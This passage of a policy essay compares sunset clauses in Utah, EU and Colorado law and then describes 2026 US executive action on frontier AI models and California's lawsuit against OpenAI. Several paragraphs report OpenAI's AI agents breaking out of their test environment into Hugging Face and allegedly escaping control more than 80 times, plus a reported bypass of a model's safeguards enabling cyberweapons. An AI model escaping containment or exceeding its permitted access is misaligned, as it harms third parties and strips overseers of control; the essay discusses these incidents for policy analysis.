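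MLex's *Utah governor signs three AI transparency bills into law* (2025) reports that the second bill, SB 226, tied the existing disclosure duty to "high-risk" interactions, such as those offering healthcare or financial advice. According to LegiPlex (2025), the bill also created a safe harbour for businesses whose AI makes certain disclosures and let the state's consumer protection division write rules. An accountant whose chatbot only books appointments would no longer have to disclose it unprompted, but one whose chatbot collects a client's financial details and recommends investments still would.

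Legislators had less than nine months of experience with the Act when their session opened in January 2025. That was too little time to show whether disclosure helped customers, but enough for businesses to complain that the duty covered trivial uses. Legislators seem to have narrowed the duty in response to such complaints, though they may have had other reasons.

A third law from the same session is a better example of learning. It set rules for mental health chatbots, which the new office had chosen as its first subject of study. The law does not cover programs that give only scripted answers or connect people to a human therapist, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Overview of Utah's 2025 Enacted AI Legislation* (2025). But the office could have studied chatbots just as well under an Act with no end date. Under the 2025 amendment, the legislature's last ordinary chance to renew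 the Act is its session in early 2027.

### The EU's message-scanning exemption

The EU's example began as a side effect of a new telecoms law. The ePrivacy Directive protects the confidentiality of communications, but for years it covered phone companies and not messaging apps or webmail. The telecoms law updated an old definition, which extended the directive to these services from 21 December 2020. Several companies had been scanning private messages for child sexual abuse material, and they now needed users' consent to do so. Facebook stopped scanning in the EU, and reports about EU users fell by more than half over the next 18 weeks, according to the American clearing house that collects them.

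Regulation 2021/1232 allowed companies to resume scanning for child abuse from August 2021, for three years, while legislators worked on a permanent law. It exempted companies from two articles of the directive if they met certain conditions, but did not require anyone to scan. The 2026 version largely repeats those conditions. In the most common method, the company compares a digital fingerprint of each image with fingerprints of images that specialists have verified as abuse. Software can also look for new abuse images, or for signs that an adult is grooming a child, but a person must confirm such a finding before the company reports it. Companies must also publish their error rates.

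The Commission had to report on how the exemption worked. It proposed a two-year extension on 30 November 2023, but didn't deliver the report meant to inform that decision, the European Commission's *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2023), until 19 December. In a statement published by the Commission, the responsible commissioner admitted that not all companies and governments had supplied clear or complete data. Members of the European Parliament wanted a standard reporting form because the companies' figures were not comparable, according to the legislative record on Parltrack. The 2024 extension required one and moved the end date to 3 April 2026.

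This was a modest example of legislators learning. They found that they could not judge the law on the evidence they had, so they changed the text to get better evidence. But for the second renewal, the European Commission's proposal of 19 December 2025 changed only the date, to April 2028. The proposal has "Not applicable" under the heading for evaluations of existing law, although the Commission had produced a second implementation report that year. The Commission also did no impact assessment, on the grounds that no materially different option was available.

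The European Parliament's *Extension of the temporary derogation from the ePrivacy Directive* (2026) records that on 11 March MEPs voted to limit routine scanning to known material, exclude end-to-end encrypted messages, which only the sender and recipient can read, and end the exemption in August 2027. National governments wanted the Commission's text unamended. Talks failed on 16 March, according to Agence Europe's *Interinstitutional negotiations on extending ePrivacy Directive derogation fail* (2026). According to a second European Parliament summary, MEPs rejected the extension on 26 March by 311 votes to 228. The law lapsed on 3 April.

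### What happened when it lapsed

The head of Europol, the EU's police agency, had expressed grave concern, as Agence Europe's *Europol fears a sharp slowdown in investigations into online child sexual abuse* reported, and Germany's federal police had warned of a drastic fall in tips. But Google, Meta, Microsoft and Snap announced that they would continue voluntary action, in a joint statement published as Microsoft's *Reaffirming our commitment to child safety in the face of European Union* (2026). The Record's *Big tech vows to continue CSAM scanning in Europe* noted the legal risk they were taking.

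Meister (2026) obtained the German police figures on child abuse tips for *Weiterhin massenhaft Hinweise auf Kindesmissbrauch*. Tips fell slightly after April but stayed above 10,000 a month, and the police could not yet link the fall to the law's expiry because the numbers always fluctuate. Only a little over half of the tips concerned anything criminal. Meister concludes that the EU never needed the exemption.

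The 2026 figures show that the largest companies were willing to keep scanning after the exemption expired, but not that the exemption was unnecessary. Tips kept arriving because these companies kept scanning on the basis of other laws or their own terms of service, and no court has settled whether those suffice. When Facebook took the view in 2020 that they did not, tips collapsed.

They are also a poor guide to what would happen if an AI safety law lapsed. The exemption permitted something these companies wanted to keep doing. A safety law imposes costly duties, which some developers would drop as soon as they could.

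On 2 July the Council, which represents national governments, sent Parliament a text reviving the exemption. At this stage of EU lawmaking, the Council's text becomes law unless a majority of all MEPs, currently 360, votes to reject or amend it. According to the European Parliament's *Combating child sexual abuse online* (2026), 314 voted to reject it and 276 voted against rejection. The exemption therefore returned, although 311 votes had been enough to end the law in March. The sunset clause had put the burden of winning a majority on supporters of scanning, but the procedure for reviving the law moved it to their opponents.

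MEPs did pass one amendment. The new regulation excludes messages to which end-to-end encryption "is, has been or will be applied", according to the Council of the European Union's *Outcome of the European Parliament's second reading* (2026). The words "will be" seem aimed at software that would scan a message on the phone before encrypting it. Governments accepted the change on 23 July, with Hungary against and Belgium abstaining, according to the Council's *Outcome of the written procedure initiated by CM 3755/26* (2026). France objected that the wording was too broad and that an expert group on encryption was due to report in November. The gap lasted almost four months, and legislators settled the most technical question in the law before the expert group had reported.

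### Colorado changed its date without a sunset clause

Colorado passed its AI Act in May 2024 with no expiry date. From February 2026, the Act was to require companies that develop or use AI for important decisions, such as hiring and lending, to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination. Governor Jared Polis signed it but asked legislators to revise it before it took effect. A bill to narrow it failed in May 2025. In a special session that August, legislators could not agree on new wording, so they postponed the start to 30 June 2026 without changing the duties. This gave them the 2026 session to try again.

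A law's start date puts pressure on its opponents, who must get the law changed before then or comply, whereas a sunset date puts pressure on supporters, who could lose the law. Businesses had spent over a year asking Colorado for changes and would have faced the duties within six months. The EU's postponement of its high-risk duties followed much the same pattern.

### Expiry dates and review clauses

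A review clause puts pressure on nobody in particular, because the law stays in force whatever the review finds. The table compares the results.

| Law | Deadline | What legislators changed |
|---|---|---|
| Utah's AI Policy Act | Expiry in May 2025 | The date and the disclosure duty, a year after the start |
| EU scanning exemption | Expiry in August 2024 | The date and the reporting form, 2 years 9 months after the start |
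| EU scanning exemption | Expiry in April 2026 | The date and the treatment of encrypted messages, 2 years 3 months after the last renewal |
| Colorado's AI Act | Start in February 2026 | The start date only in 2025, 15 months after signing |
| PSD2 (EU payments) | Review due in January 2021 | A full replacement, still awaiting its final vote |
| GDPR | Reviews in 2020 and 2024 | Nothing as a direct result |

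Expiry dates brought amendments sooner than review clauses did, and each time legislators changed more than the date. The review of PSD2 produced a far more thorough revision, but the final vote will have come nearly six years after the review date. Some newer review clauses are no stronger. California's annual review of its compute threshold can only lead to recommendations, and the first full evaluation of the AI Act is not due until 2029.

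The comparison slightly overstates the case for sunset clauses. All three renewals concerned short, narrow laws, which are easier to amend than the GDPR, and it would not be sensible to let all of data protection law expire just to make legislators review it. Evidence about how the law had worked clearly shaped only one of the three changes, the EU's reporting form. Utah's legislators narrowed a duty after only a few months' experience, and more data on error rates would not have settled the encryption dispute, which was about how much privacy to give up.

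The EU could have improved its chances of learning more by setting the evaluation earlier. The new regulation requires the Commission to report within 18 months of its entry into force. That deadline falls in late January 2028 at the earliest, and the exemption ends on 3 April. The Commission proposed one of the last two renewals more than eight months before expiry and the other more than three months before. If it keeps to that timing, it will propose renewal before the report is due. A twelve-month deadline would have given legislators the report in the summer of 2027, with time to use it.

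## US action without a federal AI statute in 2026

The United States has no general federal AI statute. In June 2026 federal officials nevertheless made one leading developer withdraw its two most advanced models and persuaded another to offer its next model to only about 20 companies at first. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026), an October analysis on the legal site Lawfare, calls the result a de facto licensing system. Conner's earlier article for the left-leaning Center for American Progress, *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, argues that no single measure creates a licence, but together they let the government decide what standards a model must meet, who gets it early and when the public can use it.

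The US government acted within hours in June 2026. This is a counterexample to the assumption that governments are slow, which underlies the argument that AI changes too fast for binding rules.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 2 June | President Trump signs an executive order on advanced AI. |
| 12 June | The Commerce Department restricts two Anthropic models, and Anthropic switches them off. |
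| 23 June | An Anthropic customer sues. |
| 26 June | The department lets selected organisations use one of the models. OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 to a small group. |
| 30 June | The department withdraws the restrictions, and general access returns the next day. |
| 8 July | The administration clears GPT-5.6 for wide release. |
| Early August | Officials finish the "voluntary framework" and keep it secret. |
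| 16 November | California sues OpenAI. |

### The order and the letter

Trump's order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), focuses on hacking. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are "covered frontier models", based on a classified test of their hacking abilities. Officials had 60 days to design a voluntary framework under which developers can give the government a covered model up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners", which the government helps to choose. Under section 3(c), nothing in that part of the order authorises mandatory licensing.

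Ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter requiring a licence before any foreign national, including those working for Anthropic in the United States, could use Claude Fable 5 or Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic could not reliably tell which users were foreign nationals, so it turned both models off for everyone within hours, according to Rozenshtein's *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026).

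David Sacks said that a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government (reportedly Amazon) had found a way around Fable's safeguards that could make a cyberweapon work, and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic replied that the method was narrow and had exposed a few minor vulnerabilities, which the government already knew about and other public models could also find. In the letter, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick cited the risk that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern would use the models, according to a Reuters report in the Miami Herald.

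Two weeks later, Lutnick let approved American organisations use Mythos 5. On 30 June he withdrew the restrictions on both models. DW reports that Anthropic had agreed, among other things, to look for security risks proactively and deal with them. Fable 5 returned on 1 July, after 19 days.

Two White House offices asked OpenAI, which had received no such letter, to limit GPT-5.6 to government-approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) describes this as the first such request to an American AI company before a launch. OpenAI said publicly that it was starting with a small group at the government's request. The administration cleared a wide release about two weeks later.

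OpenAI was legally free to refuse, but it had just seen what happened to Anthropic. In Congress in July, Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export control bureau, was asked how the government could make the next developer come forward voluntarily. He answered that companies now knew the bureau had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" (S&P Global, 2026). *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the Foundation for American Innovation, a right-leaning think tank, had already described the voluntary programme as an involuntary system of prior approval.

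Section 3(c) did not prevent any of this, because it only stops officials from treating that section of the order as a source of licensing power, and Lutnick relied on a different source.

### Why the letter needed no rulemaking

Lutnick relied on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which lets the Commerce Department require licences for exporting technology that could harm national security. The department usually describes the controlled items in published regulations, but it can also send a company an unpublished "is informed" letter, which immediately requires that company alone to get a licence for a particular export. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*, the department has used such letters fairly regularly to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular customers in China, often before issuing a wider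 public rule.

Ordinary federal rulemaking is much slower. An agency publishes a proposal, takes public comments, answers the important ones, publishes a final rule and then usually has to defend it in court. In 2009 the Government Accountability Office examined 16 rules and found that they had taken about four years on average, with a range from one year to nearly fourteen. The second revision of the children's privacy rule took almost six years. Congress exempted export controls from these procedures and from most of the usual court review. Kessler told the House committee that a letter does not even need the agreement of the State, Defense and Energy departments, which review applications for export licences.

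It is doubtful that the 2018 Act gave Lutnick the power he used. Export rules cover the release of technology to a foreigner, but someone who types a question into Fable 5 receives an answer, not the model's code or its weights (the numbers it learned in training). Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* notes that the bureau has classified cloud computing as a service outside the rules. In 2016 the bureau also explained that potential access to a technology does not count as a release, because it does not reveal the technology.

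The government's best reply is probably to point to distillation, in which a rival sends a model a huge number of questions and trains its own model on the answers. Anthropic has accused Chinese laboratories of doing this. But the same rules let a company give a foreign employee in the United States a program's compiled code, even though a determined engineer could reverse-engineer it into something like the source code. It would be odd to treat the mere possibility of copying as a release for AI models but not for other software.

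Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two more problems. First, three opinions on the bureau's website, from 2009 to 2014, put remote access to software outside export controls. A bill before Congress, which the House passed in January, would bring some of it under those controls. This suggests that the bill's sponsors thought the bureau lacked the power to do so. Second, one of the provisions Lutnick cited concerns military intelligence users in particular countries, while his letter restricted all foreigners.

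Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, asked a federal court to strike down the letter, arguing that it exceeded the department's authority. The department withdrew the restrictions a week later, while the suit was pending, so it got what it wanted from Anthropic without first having to defend its reading of the law.

Export control law had therefore fallen behind AI. Its definitions suited things that people ship or copy, but the most capable models stay on their developers' servers. Legislators had been trying to close this gap with a bill, but officials did it in an afternoon by reading "export" very broadly. However, a company can't plan for a reading that contradicts the agency's published advice.

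### What the government gave up

De Mooy (2026), an AI policy consultant, accepts that the government can reasonably review powerful models before release, but objects in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* to how it did so. Developers did not know what would trigger a review, how long it could last, or how to challenge the outcome. About 100 organisations had access to restricted models, and the government had not published how it chose them. Customers such as hospitals and banks discovered that officials could cut off a supplier overnight, with no defined process for restoring it.

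Without published criteria, outsiders also couldn't tell whether Lutnick had singled out Anthropic for good technical reasons or because of a grudge. The Pentagon had declared the company a supply-chain risk earlier in the year, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the June letter. Rozenshtein reports that the government had no plans to restrict other models with comparable hacking abilities.

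Italy's data protection authority was almost as blunt with ChatGPT in 2023, but it published its conditions and the legal duties behind them, so other developers could see what it expected and OpenAI could contest its findings. Other companies learned much less from the 30 June settlement with Anthropic.

The Commerce Department had a quick alternative that it would have had to publish. Mayer Brown points to a holding category, 0Y521, for technologies that the export lists do not yet cover. The department used it in January 2020 for AI software that analyses satellite images. It described the software covered, put the control into effect on the day of publication, and invited comments afterwards. Such listings lapse after a year unless the department extends them or moves the item to a permanent category. A similar listing for models that can find and exploit unknown software flaws would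 have applied to every American developer, but it would still have depended on the disputed idea that access is an export.

Officials have a reason to keep some details secret, because a developer that knew the exact test might train its model to pass it, and a hostile government could learn what the NSA considers dangerous. De Mooy answers that encryption export rules have long published the key length that triggers a control while the government's own methods stayed classified. Officials could likewise publish the kinds of ability that trigger a review and keep the test questions secret.

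The administration finished the framework in early August, about when the order required, but AI Now Institute's *The New Secret White House AI Rulebook* reports that only participating companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Meta and Nvidia, can see it. A start-up outside this group therefore does not know what threshold it might one day cross. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026) reports that the administration was still refusing to release information about the framework in early November.

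Speed also depends on preparation, such as hiring experts. Saif Khan, who advised the Biden administration on technology, complained that the government had not hired the experts this work needs and was left with an "opaque, almost vibes-based system", according to PYMNTS. Kessler said that the government assesses risk itself, through an AI testing centre elsewhere in the Commerce Department. If so, it should be able to give companies its reasons.

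Several critics want Congress to write a version of the power into law rather than abolish it. A proposal in War on the Rocks would create a review agency that could restrict a model only after independent experts had confirmed the danger and the agency had explained its decision in writing. Courts could review each order, and an order would lapse if the agency missed a deadline. The Center for American Progress would let the executive restrict a model temporarily, subject to disclosure and court review. Anthropic itself supports a power to block unsafe releases under a transparent statutory process.

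A statute of that kind would delay officials by days or weeks rather than years, because the slow work of deciding who may act, on what grounds and with what appeal would be done before an emergency. It would also include few details about the technology, so better models would not make it outdated.

### California uses its general laws

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November, about four months after its AI agents broke into Hugging Face. The state's new frontier AI law did not cover the incident, so he relied on two much older and broader kinds of law.

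Bonta's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites California's unfair competition law, which bans unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and its public nuisance law. Since 1872, the state's Civil Code has let officials act against public nuisances, which are harms to a whole community, such as a factory polluting a neighbourhood's air. Neither law mentions AI. Bonta argues that OpenAI misled people by promising strict controls on its experiments, and that testing dangerous models in a flawed environment endangers everyone who relies on an internet-connected computer.

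California has sued OpenAI, asking a judge to make the company change its practices and give up any profits from the risky ones (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a problem every major laboratory has found, and that the company has since strengthened its safeguards and published detailed reports.

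The suit supports part of Dickinson's case for relying on general law. A precise AI statute less than a year old missed the most serious AI incident of the summer, while two laws written without AI in mind gave the state grounds to sue. But those two laws impose broad duties and a public official is enforcing them, so the suit supports principles-based regulation at least as much as it supports leaving AI to private lawsuits and judges.

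Resolving a suit also takes much longer than filing one. In 2000 Santa Clara County sued the makers of lead paint in what became California's best-known public nuisance case, which reached trial in 2013 and settled in 2019. If the OpenAI case took half as long, the judgment would arrive in 2036 and concern models that nobody had used for years. Bonta could ask for a temporary order much sooner, but the judge would then have little to go on in deciding what counts as adequate containment of an AI agent. In Kaplow's terms, California has avoided the work of writing a rule and left that work to a court.

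California has also had trouble getting information. Bonta opened a formal investigation in August and served a subpoena on 29 September (California Attorney General's Office, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). His complaint alleges that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, but answered his subpoenas with little more than public material and redacted messages. Alabama's attorney general had issued his own subpoena on 24 August (Alabama Attorney General's Office, 2026).

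A duty to report every serious escape within a few days, even if no one was hurt, would have saved both states much of this effort and made the general laws easier to use.

### Slowing AI instead

The other way to close the gap is to slow AI development until oversight can catch up. On 28 July, a week after OpenAI disclosed the break-in, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to "deliberately pace" automated AI development, in which AI systems do much of the work of building their successors.

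Dario Amodei of Anthropic had been moving in the same direction. Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook* recounts that two days before the June letter, he called for mandatory testing by qualified outsiders and complained of a "slow and rickety policy apparatus". In September he called for a slowdown, with support from Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk. His November essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), sets out what a federal law might contain. Frontier developers would have to assess their risks, submit to outside testing and admit evaluators to their offices, and the government could block risky training. After building a much stronger model, a developer would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to help build the next one, but Amodei opposes a general pause.

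Suppose, hypothetically, that each model helps build its successor in six months. A 90-day wait would stretch the cycle to about nine months, so four generations would take three years instead of two. Most of the delay's value would come from its timing, because evaluators could examine each model before it influenced the next.

But 90 days is far too short for ordinary rulemaking, since the rules in the 2009 audit took four years on average. The pause is useful only if an agency already has the staff to test the model and the legal power to extend the pause when it finds something alarming, so it depends on quick law and does not replace it.

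There are good objections to the plan. An American statute would not bind Chinese developers such as DeepSeek and Moonshot AI, which may be why the employees asked for an international effort. It would also have to define a "much stronger" model, and a developer could avoid the wait by releasing several modest improvements instead of one large one. Compute would be a poor measure of strength, for the same reasons it is failing in California. And a government can hardly enforce a limit on what a company does with an unreleased model unless someone inside the company can see it, so the proposal for resident evaluators seems essential to the rest of the plan.

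Sacks called the November plan "regulatory capture", meaning rules that the regulated companies shape to suit themselves, according to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (2026). His suspicion of the companies' motive is reasonable. As with the 10²⁵ threshold, the costs would fall most heavily on small firms, and four rival companies asking to slow down together could be protecting their lead.

This charge fits the waiting period less well than the rest of the plan, because the wait would fall on whoever had just built the strongest model, and competitors could use those months to catch up. A company-size threshold would spare small firms. Capture would probably do the most damage in the choice of evaluators, and legislators could keep companies from choosing their own.

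Regulating without a statute is also vulnerable to capture. The reported complaint that led to the June letter came from Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power. The framework that followed is open to the largest companies and closed to their potential competitors. A public bill at least lets those competitors read the terms and object before Congress votes.
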